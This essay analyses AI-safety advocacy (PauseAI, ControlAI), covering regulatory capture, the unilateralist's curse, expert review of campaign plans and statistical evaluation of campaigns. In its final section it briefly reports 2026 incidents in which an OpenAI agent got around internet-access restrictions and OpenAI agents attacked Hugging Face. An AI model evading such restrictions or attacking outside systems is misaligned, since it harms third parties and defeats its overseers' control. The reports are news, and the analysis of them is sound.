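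The historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about the railways' power. According to the argument, the railways later used it to suppress competition. There is good evidence that some railway men saw the opportunity. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal.

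Farmers who had demanded protection in the 1880s waited about 20 years, until 1906, for Congress to give the commission effective power over rates. The commission then refused increases that the railways badly wanted, so the railways did not simply control it from the start. But from 1935 it also regulated lorries, which protected railways and established haulage firms from new competitors.

In one imagined case for AI, the leading companies form a body to regulate themselves and persuade governments to include it on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel then approves their research and forbids their competitors'. Even a treaty might exempt "safety research" in a way that lets a few companies carry on much as before. The public would think the problem was solved, and the companies would be harder to challenge. Hostile interests might also use the movement against American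 companies alone, leaving China in the lead.

One participant replied that this argument demanded a foolproof plan before anyone could act. Another said that even the imagined consortium would be better than an unregulated race, because fewer companies would be racing. That is reasonable if the consortium is cautious. But if it races internally under legal protection, the campaign will have used up public concern and made a better law less likely. The person who passed on the argument didn't think it was a good enough reason to stop campaigning. He considered capture a real danger, but not likely or bad enough to outweigh the benefits of public support for a halt.

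In its reply, PauseAI accepted that good intentions aren't enough and that a campaign has to show its plan is robust. It said capture mainly threatens unorganised groups that share a grievance but have no clear demand, such as Occupy Wall Street. PauseAI wants to build an organisation with trained members and a demand specific enough that people will notice any change to it. It also counts on its non-partisan approach to stop either party from taking over a large part of its membership. Its headquarters can withdraw a national chapter's right to use the name, and local groups must refer important press enquiries upwards. When the reply appeared, headquarters hadn't yet secured control of all the chapters' websites and social media accounts.

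A director of PauseAI Australia described members spotting the danger themselves. A volunteer had suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could turn such a scheme into a sham, and described how they had done this with environmental claims.

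These safeguards protect PauseAI better than they protect its cause. Headquarters can expel a chapter that starts campaigning about something else, but it can't stop a senator from citing public fear of AI in support of a weak bill. With a clear demand, PauseAI's members could see that the bill was weak and say so publicly. Whether anyone listened would depend on how many voters knew the difference between that bill and a pause.

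The best reply in PauseAI's defence is that people are becoming more worried about AI anyway, so somebody will use their concern whether or not PauseAI exists. A supporter in France thought a public movement about AI was inevitable, and that without PauseAI it would form around jobs, copyright or some other risk. The 2026 elections support this. Democratic candidates campaigned on data centres and billionaires without any apparent help from PauseAI, and AI companies and their investors paid for both of the biggest political funds.

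But the elections also support the capture argument, since experienced politicians did use public concern for their own purposes. The rejoinder is a good reason to have a group that keeps asking for a treaty, but not to spend most of its money on making more people worried. If others will use that worry anyway, influence over what they ask for is scarcer than the worry itself.

### Spokespeople, money and allies

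Campaigners can't control what party leaders say, but they can avoid relying on one party's leaders. An American group should recruit Republican and Democratic spokespeople before it has a bill to promote, and have each speak mainly to their own party's voters. If a prominent Democrat offers to launch the campaign, the group can wait until a Republican of similar standing will appear too, or launch with scientists instead. It may lose a news story this way, and turning down a Democrat will be difficult when so many are newly interested. The group should also avoid endorsing candidates.

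Two early signs of failure are Republicans who agree in private becoming unwilling to say so publicly, and every new sponsor of a bill coming from one party. Polls will take longer to confirm the problem. In a typical poll with about 350 supporters of each party, the gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap would have to change by about 10 points between two polls before anyone could be confident it had moved. The group should ask the same question each time and look first at people who follow politics closely, since Zaller's account implies they will split by party first.

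Publishing donors' names won't fully answer Leicht's objection, because it also helps officials trace the money. Secrecy is worse, because if opponents uncover a hidden donor, they can present it as proof of astroturfing. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, and HR NEWS argues that the safety side also has a transparency problem. Pull the Plug's anonymous backer from the AI industry is an obvious example. A group should name its large donors, disclose any links to AI companies and tell politicians when it has organised the letters they receive. It should worry if one donor provides a growing share of its income, or if officials start answering its letters by asking who paid for them.

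Alliances are harder to limit, because small groups need more people. About half the people at PauseAI UK's biggest march came with Pull the Plug. A workable rule is to form alliances for a single event with one agreed demand, and to seek partners with differing politics. For instance, churches and parents' groups could balance unions and environmentalists. Partners can campaign for other causes elsewhere, but speakers and banners at the event should keep to the agreed demand. If reporters mostly describe a partner's cause, or new volunteers can't explain what the campaign wants, the rule isn't working.

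The group also needs to decide, before any bill appears, which omissions would make it oppose one. With advice from policy specialists, it might insist that a law cover systems that companies use only internally, that inspectors be independent of the industry and that companies get no exemption for research they label as safety work. Publishing these conditions early makes it harder for politicians to claim the movement's support for a law that fails them, and harder for the group's own leaders to accept such a law because they want a victory. If leaders start explaining to members why an exemption doesn't matter, that may be a sign that the group is already being captured.

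## Planning and outside review before a campaign starts

Rules about allies, donors and unacceptable bills help only if organisers apply them with good judgement. Organisers who have spent months on a plan want it to be good, and people who doubted it may have left or stopped objecting. Even organisers without this bias should be wary of their own confidence, because other groups are considering the same actions, and a harmful action can go ahead if just one group misjudges it.

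The more groups that can each act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly go ahead with a harmful action. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten groups could each disrupt a minister's speech about AI, the disruption would harm the cause, and each group has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. For *N* groups that each have an independent chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

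Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and nine groups out of ten usually get the answer right. The harm happens because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. A group about to try something that every other group has considered and rejected should ask what the others noticed.

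The curse can be strong even with few groups. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, the action is clearly bad, but there is still about a 50 percent chance that at least one of four agents tries it. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries acting under one name, and one person can hold a hunger strike alone.

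The 65 percent figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Campaigners against AI read many of the same essays and train at the same events, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten groups always agreed, the chance of the harmful action would fall to 10 percent, but consulting the other nine would give no protection. This is a good reason to consult people outside the movement too.

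### Remedies, and the opposite mistake

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the groups to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not settle the matter, since people often still disagree after a full discussion.

A group that can't consult the others can correct its own estimate of a plan's value by asking how good the plan would be if every other group had rejected it, because its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. Few organisers could estimate the value of a march this precisely, but they can still demand a stronger case for an action that other groups have turned down.

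The remaining remedy is to defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote while continuing to argue. When a vote isn't possible, a group can instead act only if it thinks a majority would agree, though people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. The best precedent is the pause that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

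Deferring too much causes the opposite mistake. If ten groups each have a veto, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good action to be harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that somebody blocks it. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this weakness, as do coalitions in which every partner must approve each leaflet. The same arithmetic gives the results of rules between these extremes:

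| Rule for ten groups | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 65% | Almost none |
| One other group must agree | 26% | Almost none |
| Two other groups must agree | 7% | Almost none |
| A majority (six of ten) must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Every group has a veto | Almost none | 65% |

Requiring two other groups to agree removes most of the danger, even if the group with the plan can keep asking the other nine until two agree. It is also much easier to arrange than a vote. But if the groups tend to overlook the same problems, the rule will work less well than the table suggests.

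Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the American government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors who were right better than those who did harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and the withholding of money already discourage independent action, so another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead.

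That objection applies well to AI protests. In early 2023, a vote among organisations working on extinction risk might easily have rejected public campaigning, because so many people in the field feared it, and PauseAI would then never have started. But its first protest involved only a handful of people in Brussels, and a failure would have had few consequences. It makes sense to let groups try small actions they can easily abandon, and to expect them to consult others before an action that could affect the whole movement, such as a blockade or a campaign launched with one party's leader.

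### What groups do already

Most of PauseAI's safeguards are internal. Every member signs a code of conduct. Every chapter adopts the same mission, public positions and messaging guidance, and can add to these but not contradict them. About twenty people used to share the leadership, with different people at each meeting, but since December 2025 a small paid team has run the organisation and answered to a board.

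Training catches some mistakes before politicians see them. About 80 people from 15 countries attended PauseAI's training conference in Brussels in February 2026. In Australia, an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician or discuss it afterwards. This kind of review takes little effort and seems useful, given that one of the Australian founders spent about six hours writing a first email and described their first meeting as woeful.

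PauseAI's leaders have also published a list of ways the movement could fail, with an early sign and a response for each. If coverage starts calling the movement Luddite, for example, they plan to return to a positive demand and keep their distance from general hostility to AI. If a group connected with them advocates violence, they promise to break with it publicly. The list also covers capture, the use of the movement's arguments to justify a race with China, and PauseAI taking money from better projects. It has no entry for a demand going out of date or for opinion splitting along party lines, although the leaders say elsewhere that they choose non-partisan language.

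These safeguards leave two gaps. Headquarters will usually expel a chapter only after it has done something wrong, and the rules don't apply to PauseAI US. One reader of PauseAI's fundraising statement refused to donate to either organisation, partly because of what the reader called personal attacks on social media by the head of PauseAI US. Another reader liked much of what she had written. Her posts affect the federation's reputation, but it has no power to review them, and a review of planned events wouldn't catch a careless post anyway.

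No AI campaign is known to have published an independent review of its plans before starting. StakeOut.AI and Campaign for AI Safety, two small groups formed in 2023, might have set an early example, but no such review by either has been found. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab offered to advise at least two large AI advocacy organisations on messages and strategy, and to run experiments. It has published its British trial of messages, but no account of the advice has been found. If a group tells a funder that experts have approved its campaign, the funder should ask for the experts' names and written comments.

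### A review in eight steps

In a useful review, organizers ask each person about what they know. An AI researcher can correct a claim about AI but may know nothing about policing, and a lawyer can't say whether a treaty would work. The message test comes late because it costs money and an earlier check may change the wording.

| Step | Who does it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the theory of change | The organisers | A missing link, such as a demand that nobody in the audience can grant |
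| 2. Check the facts | AI researchers, including one who doubts the extinction argument | False or outdated claims, and disputed figures presented as consensus |
| 3. Check the demand | People who draft laws or treaties | Loopholes, outdated thresholds, and measures that would help a careless rival |
| 4. Check the tactics | Protest researchers and an experienced organiser | Methods that have cost similar movements support |
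| 5. Check the law | A lawyer who practises where the action will happen | Criminal offences, libel, and breaches of charity or election rules |
| 6. Test the message | A random sample of the intended audience | Wording that people misunderstand or that lowers support |
| 7. Imagine failure | The organisers and somebody who dislikes the plan | Accidents, hostile guests, and other problems outside any one expert's subject |
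| 8. Set conditions for stopping | The organisers, in writing | The temptation to continue because people have already worked so hard |

The psychologist Gary Klein calls the seventh step a premortem. Each person assumes the action has already failed and writes down why, before hearing anyone else's answer. This makes it easier for members to criticise a plan their friends are excited about.

#### A blockade goes to review

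In this invented case, a London group with 40 active members wants to block the doors of an AI company's office in four weeks, on the day the company releases a new system. Its leaflet says most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent. The group demands a law against using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train any system.

The organisers' first theory of change is that the blockade will attract reporters, the public will become alarmed and Parliament will pass the law. When they write it down, they notice that nobody at the office can pass a law, and that they haven't planned to contact anyone who can. They list 20 members of Parliament and ask each volunteer to write to one that week.

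Two AI researchers check the leaflet. One considers extinction very unlikely, but both agree that the leaflet's range of 10 to 50 percent is not a consensus. The group replaces it with the survey median of 5 percent. A policy drafter then warns that the computing threshold will go out of date, so the group drops it and asks for compulsory independent testing and an international pause.

During the tactics check, a protest researcher says that a blockade could reduce sympathy for the group and would hardly slow the company. She recommends a lawful rally across the street. An experienced organiser replies that reporters will ignore 40 people standing on a pavement. The group chooses the rally but invites two former AI company employees to speak, which gives reporters a better reason to come.

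The lawyer confirms that blocking the doors could lead to arrests, and warns that people who plan an illegal protest can face heavier sentences than they expect. In 2024 a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison for conspiring to disrupt the M25 motorway, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Organizers normally have to give the police at least six days' notice of a march, but not of a stationary rally. The lawyer also deletes a sentence accusing a named executive of lying, because the group can't prove it.

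For the message test, 1,500 adults read the new leaflet and another 1,500 read one about an unrelated subject. Support for compulsory testing is 64 percent in the first group and 61 percent in the second. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so the leaflet might raise support by 6 points or do nothing. It is unlikely to lower support by more than about half a point, which is what the campaigners most needed to know. If 600 of the 3,000 are Conservative voters, the margin for them is about 8 points, so the test could detect only a very large loss of Conservative support.

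Members then imagine how the rally could fail. One pictures a stranger breaking a window, another thinks a partner group will bring banners about immigration, and a third worries that the company will postpone the release. The group appoints stewards, tells its partners which banners to bring, and prepares a statement condemning violence. It also decides to cancel the rally if anyone attacks an AI company or its staff in the week before, and to end it if people block the doors and refuse to move. If fewer than 25 people come, the group won't hold another rally for six months.

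The reviewers reject the blockade and approve the rally. The rally may still achieve nothing, because removing errors from a plan doesn't make people pay attention to the event. The reviewers could not have stopped the organisers from going ahead with the blockade. But because two other groups must agree, the organisers would have had to show the reviewers' objections to at least two groups that would share the consequences.

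### Can experts tell what will work?

Experts can check a campaign's facts and legality against what is true now, but to check its tactics they have to predict how the public will react. There is good evidence that people who work in politics are poor at such predictions.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to measure how far 172 written messages on 21 political issues each changed opinion, then asked political practitioners and ordinary people to predict the results. The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge* quotes an early version of the study, which included 1,524 practitioners, who made 22,763 predictions, and 21,247 members of the public. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*,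 both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks during the pandemic. The academics and practitioners were more accurate, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages produced. Campaigners should therefore expect a reviewer to overestimate the effect of any leaflet, including the one the reviewer recommends.

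Asking members of the public which message they find persuasive isn't much safer. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* started with messages about COVID-19 that people had rated as more persuasive than a standard one. In later experiments, none of the four best consistently made people more willing to follow health advice than the standard message did, and one that had seemed to work failed about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. The American test of AI messages by Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on people's choices of the most compelling message, so its ranking may not show which message would change minds.

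This makes experiments with a comparison group valuable, and political campaigns often use them. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which more than 500,000 people watched advertisements (617 in total) or an unrelated video. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement moved stated voting intentions by 0.8 percentage points. It was common for an advertisement's true effect to be about 50 percent larger or smaller than average.

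Researchers also recorded features such as the advertisements' tone, speaker and emotional appeal, but hardly any of these predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. All the main features together explained at most 39 percent of the variation in effects on voting intentions, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the original figure of 32 percent. So although opening with children did well in an American test in October 2025, a British group shouldn't assume it will do well in 2027.

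Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a campaign would gain by testing its advertisements and showing the best one. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent.

| Media budget | Votes won without testing | Extra votes from testing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 (32% more) |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 (61% more) |

Larger campaigns gain more from testing because they can afford to show the better advertisement more times. In the simulations, the best share of the media budget to spend on testing was 10 to 13 percent. But the experiments covered only video advertisements for Democratic candidates and excluded those about issues. Effects in the surveys were about 100 times larger than in real campaigns, and nobody has confirmed that the best advertisement in a survey is still the best outside it. Four of the study's eight authors had a financial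 interest in Swayable, the company that ran the tests.

A small group would gain much less. At the $2.50 a person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, the test in the invented case would cost about $7,500. If 1,000 leaflets normally produce 20 letters to politicians, and testing finds a version that produces 50 percent more, a group that prints 1,000 leaflets gets 10 more letters at a testing cost of $750 each. A federation that uses the same wording on 100,000 leaflets gets 1,000 more letters at $7.50 each. So it would make sense for PauseAI's headquarters to test messages for all its chapters, and for local groups to print the versions that pass.

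A full research programme costs more. In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 and six months to run experiments in Britain and the United States, interview 20 to 30 leaders and funders, and study earlier movements. That was close to half of PauseAI UK's annual budget. Social Change Lab warned that the debate about AI might move faster than the research, so it promised to share early findings.

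### Objections to expert review

Reviewers may have conflicts of interest. Many of the people best able to check a claim about advanced AI have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. They may be right about the facts and still prefer a demand that wouldn't hurt the company. A group can ask reviewers to declare these ties and to answer only narrow questions, such as whether a sentence is true, rather than whether the protest should happen.

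A preference for inside strategies can distort advice even if no money is involved. A policy expert whose influence depends on good relations with officials will suffer if a protest embarrasses them but get little credit if the protest goes well, and so has good reason to recommend caution every time. Leicht, who advises policy organisations to stay away from the movement, would presumably reject most marches, however well planned. His criticism could still be useful in the premortem, which aims to find problems and doesn't require anyone to agree with him.

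Protest researchers may be biased towards protest. Social Change Lab would be an obvious choice to check tactics, but its Manifund proposal lists Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate activism, among its recent funders. Its founder also worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. A group that asks only Social Change Lab about a blockade may get a more favourable answer than one that also asks a sceptic, though these ties don't make the lab's research wrong.

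Giving all these people a veto would block too many good plans. If five reviewers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, they would block it 41 percent of the time. It would be better to let reviewers block only false statements and unlawful acts, and to treat their other comments as advice. Organisers who overrule a reviewer can write down why. They will be less likely to overrule carelessly if they know that a funder or another group will read the explanation.

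Delay also makes a campaign less effective, because public attention after an AI accident may last only a week or two. In the invented example given earlier, the campaign's expected benefit was a 0.09 percentage point cut in extinction risk, and its expected harm was a 0.05 point increase, for a net cut of 0.04. If review halves the harm but the delay loses a fifth of the benefit, the net cut grows slightly, to 0.047. If the delay instead loses a third of the benefit, the net cut shrinks to 0.035, and the group would have done better to skip the review. The break-even point is a loss of about 28 percent of the benefit.

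Groups can avoid most of this delay by reviewing plans before they need them. They can settle the demand, the legal arrangements, the stewards' instructions and most of a leaflet in advance, even though they can't know which company will have the next accident. After the accident, only the new facts need checking, which a researcher could do in an afternoon. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system and used it when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Volunteers said its briefing helped them explain the news, but this doesn't show whether the system would have caught a bad idea.

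The strongest reason to doubt that review prevents backfire is that no trial has shown it does, and a convincing trial is hardly possible. If 5 percent of campaigns backfired and review cut this to 2.5 percent, researchers would need about 900 reviewed and 900 unreviewed campaigns to detect the difference reliably, as well as an agreed way to tell which had backfired. The whole movement against extinction-level risk has run far fewer campaigns than that.

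Outside review could do harm if a group treats approval as proof of safety and attempts something bolder than it otherwise would have. The case for review is stronger for checking a leaflet than for judging a tactic. Correcting a statistic or deleting a libel takes little effort and clearly improves the leaflet. A protest researcher's approval of a risky tactic deserves much less trust, because it depends on the kind of prediction that political professionals have been shown to make badly.

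## Judging afterwards whether a campaign helped

Even professionals are bad at predicting what will work, so organisers have to find out afterwards what did. They need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. They can estimate the latter from a similar place or group that the campaign didn't reach, such as another town or politicians nobody contacted.

Evaluators have to judge a campaign's effects on attention, opinion, political support and policy separately, because it can succeed at one and fail at another. In 2021 Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won real changes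 in policy.

Soaring gas prices that autumn are an obvious rival explanation. One check would be to count articles about heat pumps over the same months. Heat pumps also reduce gas use, but Insulate Britain wasn't campaigning for them. If coverage of heat pumps rose just as fast, the protests probably explain little of the interest in insulation.

An AI campaign could make similar comparisons:

| Link | What to record | What to compare it with |
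|---|---|---|
| Attention | Articles that explain extinction risk or a pause | Weeks with similar AI news and no protest |
| Opinion | Answers to the same question each time | Similar towns the campaign didn't reach |
| Organisation | Newcomers still active after six months | Sign-ups in countries that had the same news but no campaign |
| Politicians | Speeches, questions, signatures and bills | Politicians whom nobody approached |
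| Policy | Clauses added, kept or removed | Drafts from before the campaign |
| Companies | Dated decisions and the reasons given | Companies that had similar incidents but no protests |

Whether a campaign appears to have helped also depends on when it is evaluated. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. Its organising committee formed in 1787, and Parliament heavily defeated a bill to end the slave trade in 1791. An evaluator that year would have recorded a failure, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and ended slavery about three decades later. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, and the people running almost any failing campaign could use abolition as an excuse. It is better to choose the measures and the evaluation date before the campaign starts.

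### Why surveys miss small marches

Suppose 50 percent of the public supported a pause before a campaign and 52 percent supported it afterwards. Two surveys of different people would vary by chance even if nobody changed their mind, so they need to be large enough to distinguish a real change from luck. The number of people needed in each survey is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

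Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (called 80 percent power). With 0.50 and 0.52, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people in each survey. At $2.50 a person, the price in the earlier example of message testing, the two surveys would cost $49,000, well over a third of PauseAI UK's annual budget.

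The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so halving the change quadruples the number of people:

| Change in support | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people before a campaign and another 1,000 afterwards can reliably detect only a change of about 6 points.

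A march of 300 people could not move national opinion that much. Even if each person on the London march of February 2026 had won over 100 others, that would be 30,000 new supporters, or 0.06 percent of Britain's roughly 54 million adults. Detecting that change would take nearly 13 million people in each survey. Surveying only London, with about 7 million adults, would still take about 210,000 people each time.

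Even a large enough survey would show only that opinion had changed, and the cause might be that week's news. To separate the march's effect from the news's, researchers would also have to survey a city that had the same news but no march. Comparing the two cities adds uncertainty, which doubles the sample each survey needs. Detecting a 2-point effect would therefore take about 19,600 people in each of four surveys, one before and one after the march in each city.

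Interviewing the same people twice requires a much smaller sample than interviewing two separate groups, because most people give the same answer both times. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.8, about 2,000 people are enough to detect a 2-point change. However, some people will drop out, and the first interview may make the rest think more about AI.

### What a small group can count

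A small group will learn more by tracking what the politicians it contacts do afterwards. PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and generated over 5,000 calls and emails. These numbers measure effort, but they don't show how many people sent the emails, how many offices received them, or whether any lawmaker then did something new.

PauseAI also started tracking its campaigns fairly recently. Da Rui and Fournes say it had no actual participation numbers until it ran its first campaign with its own email tool. Volunteers in its Australian chapter compare the replies to different emails, but one of the chapter's founders said in a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they were still working out how to track which actions were effective.

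To keep a useful log, volunteers need to record what each politician has already said about AI before anyone makes contact. Afterwards they can add replies, meetings, speeches, parliamentary questions and votes. Without the earlier record, they may credit the campaign with persuading an MP who has worried about AI for years.

A group can also turn its ordinary work into an experiment. Suppose it wants to brief 60 MPs who have never mentioned extinction risk, but has time for only 30 this spring. It picks those 30 at random and briefs the rest in autumn. If 8 of the first 30 raise the subject in Parliament before autumn, and only 1 of the other 30 does, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 40. Sixty MPs can be enough where thousands of voters wouldn't be, because the effect on each person is so much larger. The result will be less clear if the MPs discuss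 the briefings with each other.

This kind of experiment has worked with real legislators. In 2015 Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported a study in which constituents phoned randomly chosen members of the Michigan legislature about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. An anti-bullying bill has few rich opponents, so calls for a pause would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the study is better evidence that contacting politicians works than any count of emails sent.

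### The Senate vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had already passed a ten-year version. Public opposition, including from activists worried about extinction, should get some of the credit, but it is unclear how much difference those activists made.

Leicht gives Steve Bannon and other populist conservatives far more credit than he gives PauseAI. He opposes building an AI safety movement, so he has a reason to play down its achievements, but the other evidence supports him. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected to the ban, which would have taken power from their states. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate, but abandoned it a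 day later.

The final margin is misleading because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans for a majority, so a campaign that wants credit for the result has to show that it influenced those few Republicans. A record of which offices its volunteers called, and when those senators took their positions, would help, but none has been published.

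Public opposition probably helped to defeat the ban, but extinction campaigners probably contributed little. The victory still mattered for their cause because it left states free to pass laws such as the audit requirement Illinois adopted a year later. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### British parliamentarians

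ControlAI can make a stronger claim about the hundred or more British parliamentarians who publicly backed its campaign. Leticia García, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. ControlAI wrote the statement that the politicians signed, and most of them would probably never have heard of it without being asked.

That doesn't mean the briefings changed their minds. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried, and some may sign because supporting a cross-party statement does them no harm. The two Houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so a hundred supporters are about one in fourteen. ControlAI could make its evidence much stronger by publishing how many politicians it invited, how many came and how many of those signed, along with what each had said about AI before.

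Its results also overlap with PauseAI UK's. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several MPs who signed the chapter's letter to Google DeepMind later spoke in the Westminster Hall debate that the chapter helped to organise. The chapter also showed MPs and peers a documentary about a failed Californian AI bill. If the same MP signed both groups' statements and went to the screening, that MP could be counted as a convert three times, and a funder who added up the counts would overestimate what had changed.

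The claim that the letter won the AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro is weaker. The chapter only pointed out the timing, but an automatic summary beneath its post turned this into a causal claim, saying the author attributed the access at least partly to the letter. A document showing that Google planned the access before the letter appeared would refute the claim, while an internal message citing the letter as a reason would support it.

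ControlAI has probably changed what some politicians are willing to say, which is more than most campaigns can show. It did so mainly through inside strategies, so its success is poor evidence that marches work. It has had no visible effect on legislation yet, since British law still doesn't require the most powerful systems to undergo independent tests. A better test of support will come when signatories have to vote against their own party.

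### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have the clearest local victories. When residents petition a planning authority and it refuses permission, the link between pressure and result is easy to trace. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that it delayed.

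Some of those projects might have failed anyway, because developers struggle to get enough electricity and often propose more sites than they intend to use. A town may therefore celebrate stopping a building that the company would have cancelled. To allow for this, researchers could compare the cancelled projects with similar proposals that nobody opposed.

The connection with extinction is much weaker, because a company that loses one site can build on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protesters block 10 percent of planned computing capacity and companies build four-fifths of it elsewhere in time, so the industry loses 2 percent. If capacity triples every year, the industry makes up that loss in about a week. Even if companies built none of it elsewhere, the delay would be only about five weeks.

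Local opposition works well for the neighbours, but there is no good evidence that it has lowered the risk of extinction. It could raise the risk slightly if it drove construction to countries with weaker oversight. The better argument for it is political, since the midterm elections suggested that candidates can oppose the AI industry and win.

### The companies' pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies did some of what protesters had been asking for. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported. In late September the company stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

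The largest San Francisco march of the year took place on 11 July, and according to OpenAI's report, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. An evaluator who only compared OpenAI's behaviour in June and August could not tell whether the march or the attack led to the pause.

The details of the pauses are more informative. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that seemed dangerous after its security failures, and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. Trazzi's marchers had asked each company head to promise to pause if every other major company did. OpenAI's pauses didn't depend on what rivals did, so they look much more like a reaction to the incidents than a concession to the marchers.

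The companies' calls for a general slowdown are harder to explain. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) linked such calls to growing fears of a rogue takeover. Years of campaigning may have made it easier to support the idea publicly, but neither man is known to have credited protesters. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, but neither made the conditional promise to pause that Trazzi had demanded.

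Employees may have more influence than outsiders, because companies need their skills and can't easily dismiss their warnings as ignorant. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic received worldwide coverage only days before Amodei's essay, so it is another possible cause. On 19 November Coxon addressed protesters outside the company's headquarters. In Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he said that only political action would slow the AI companies down, and accused Anthropic of wanting to start recursive self-improvement in 2027. By that evening, after its first day on the stock market, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion, so investors evidently weren't expecting a long halt.

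Governments also did more that autumn. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that a new American government body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. It commissioned a report on risks including loss of control of AI systems, and asked an official to set up a way to report incidents. These steps follow naturally from a summer of incidents, and none of them requires a company to slow down.

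In November, leaders and company heads meeting in France agreed on three priorities: better independent evaluation of the most advanced systems, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes the French president citing children, democracy and national security as reasons to regulate advanced AI. He didn't mention campaigners or extinction. PauseAI France is one of the federation's strongest chapters and may have had some influence on the mood, but no evidence links it to the agreement.

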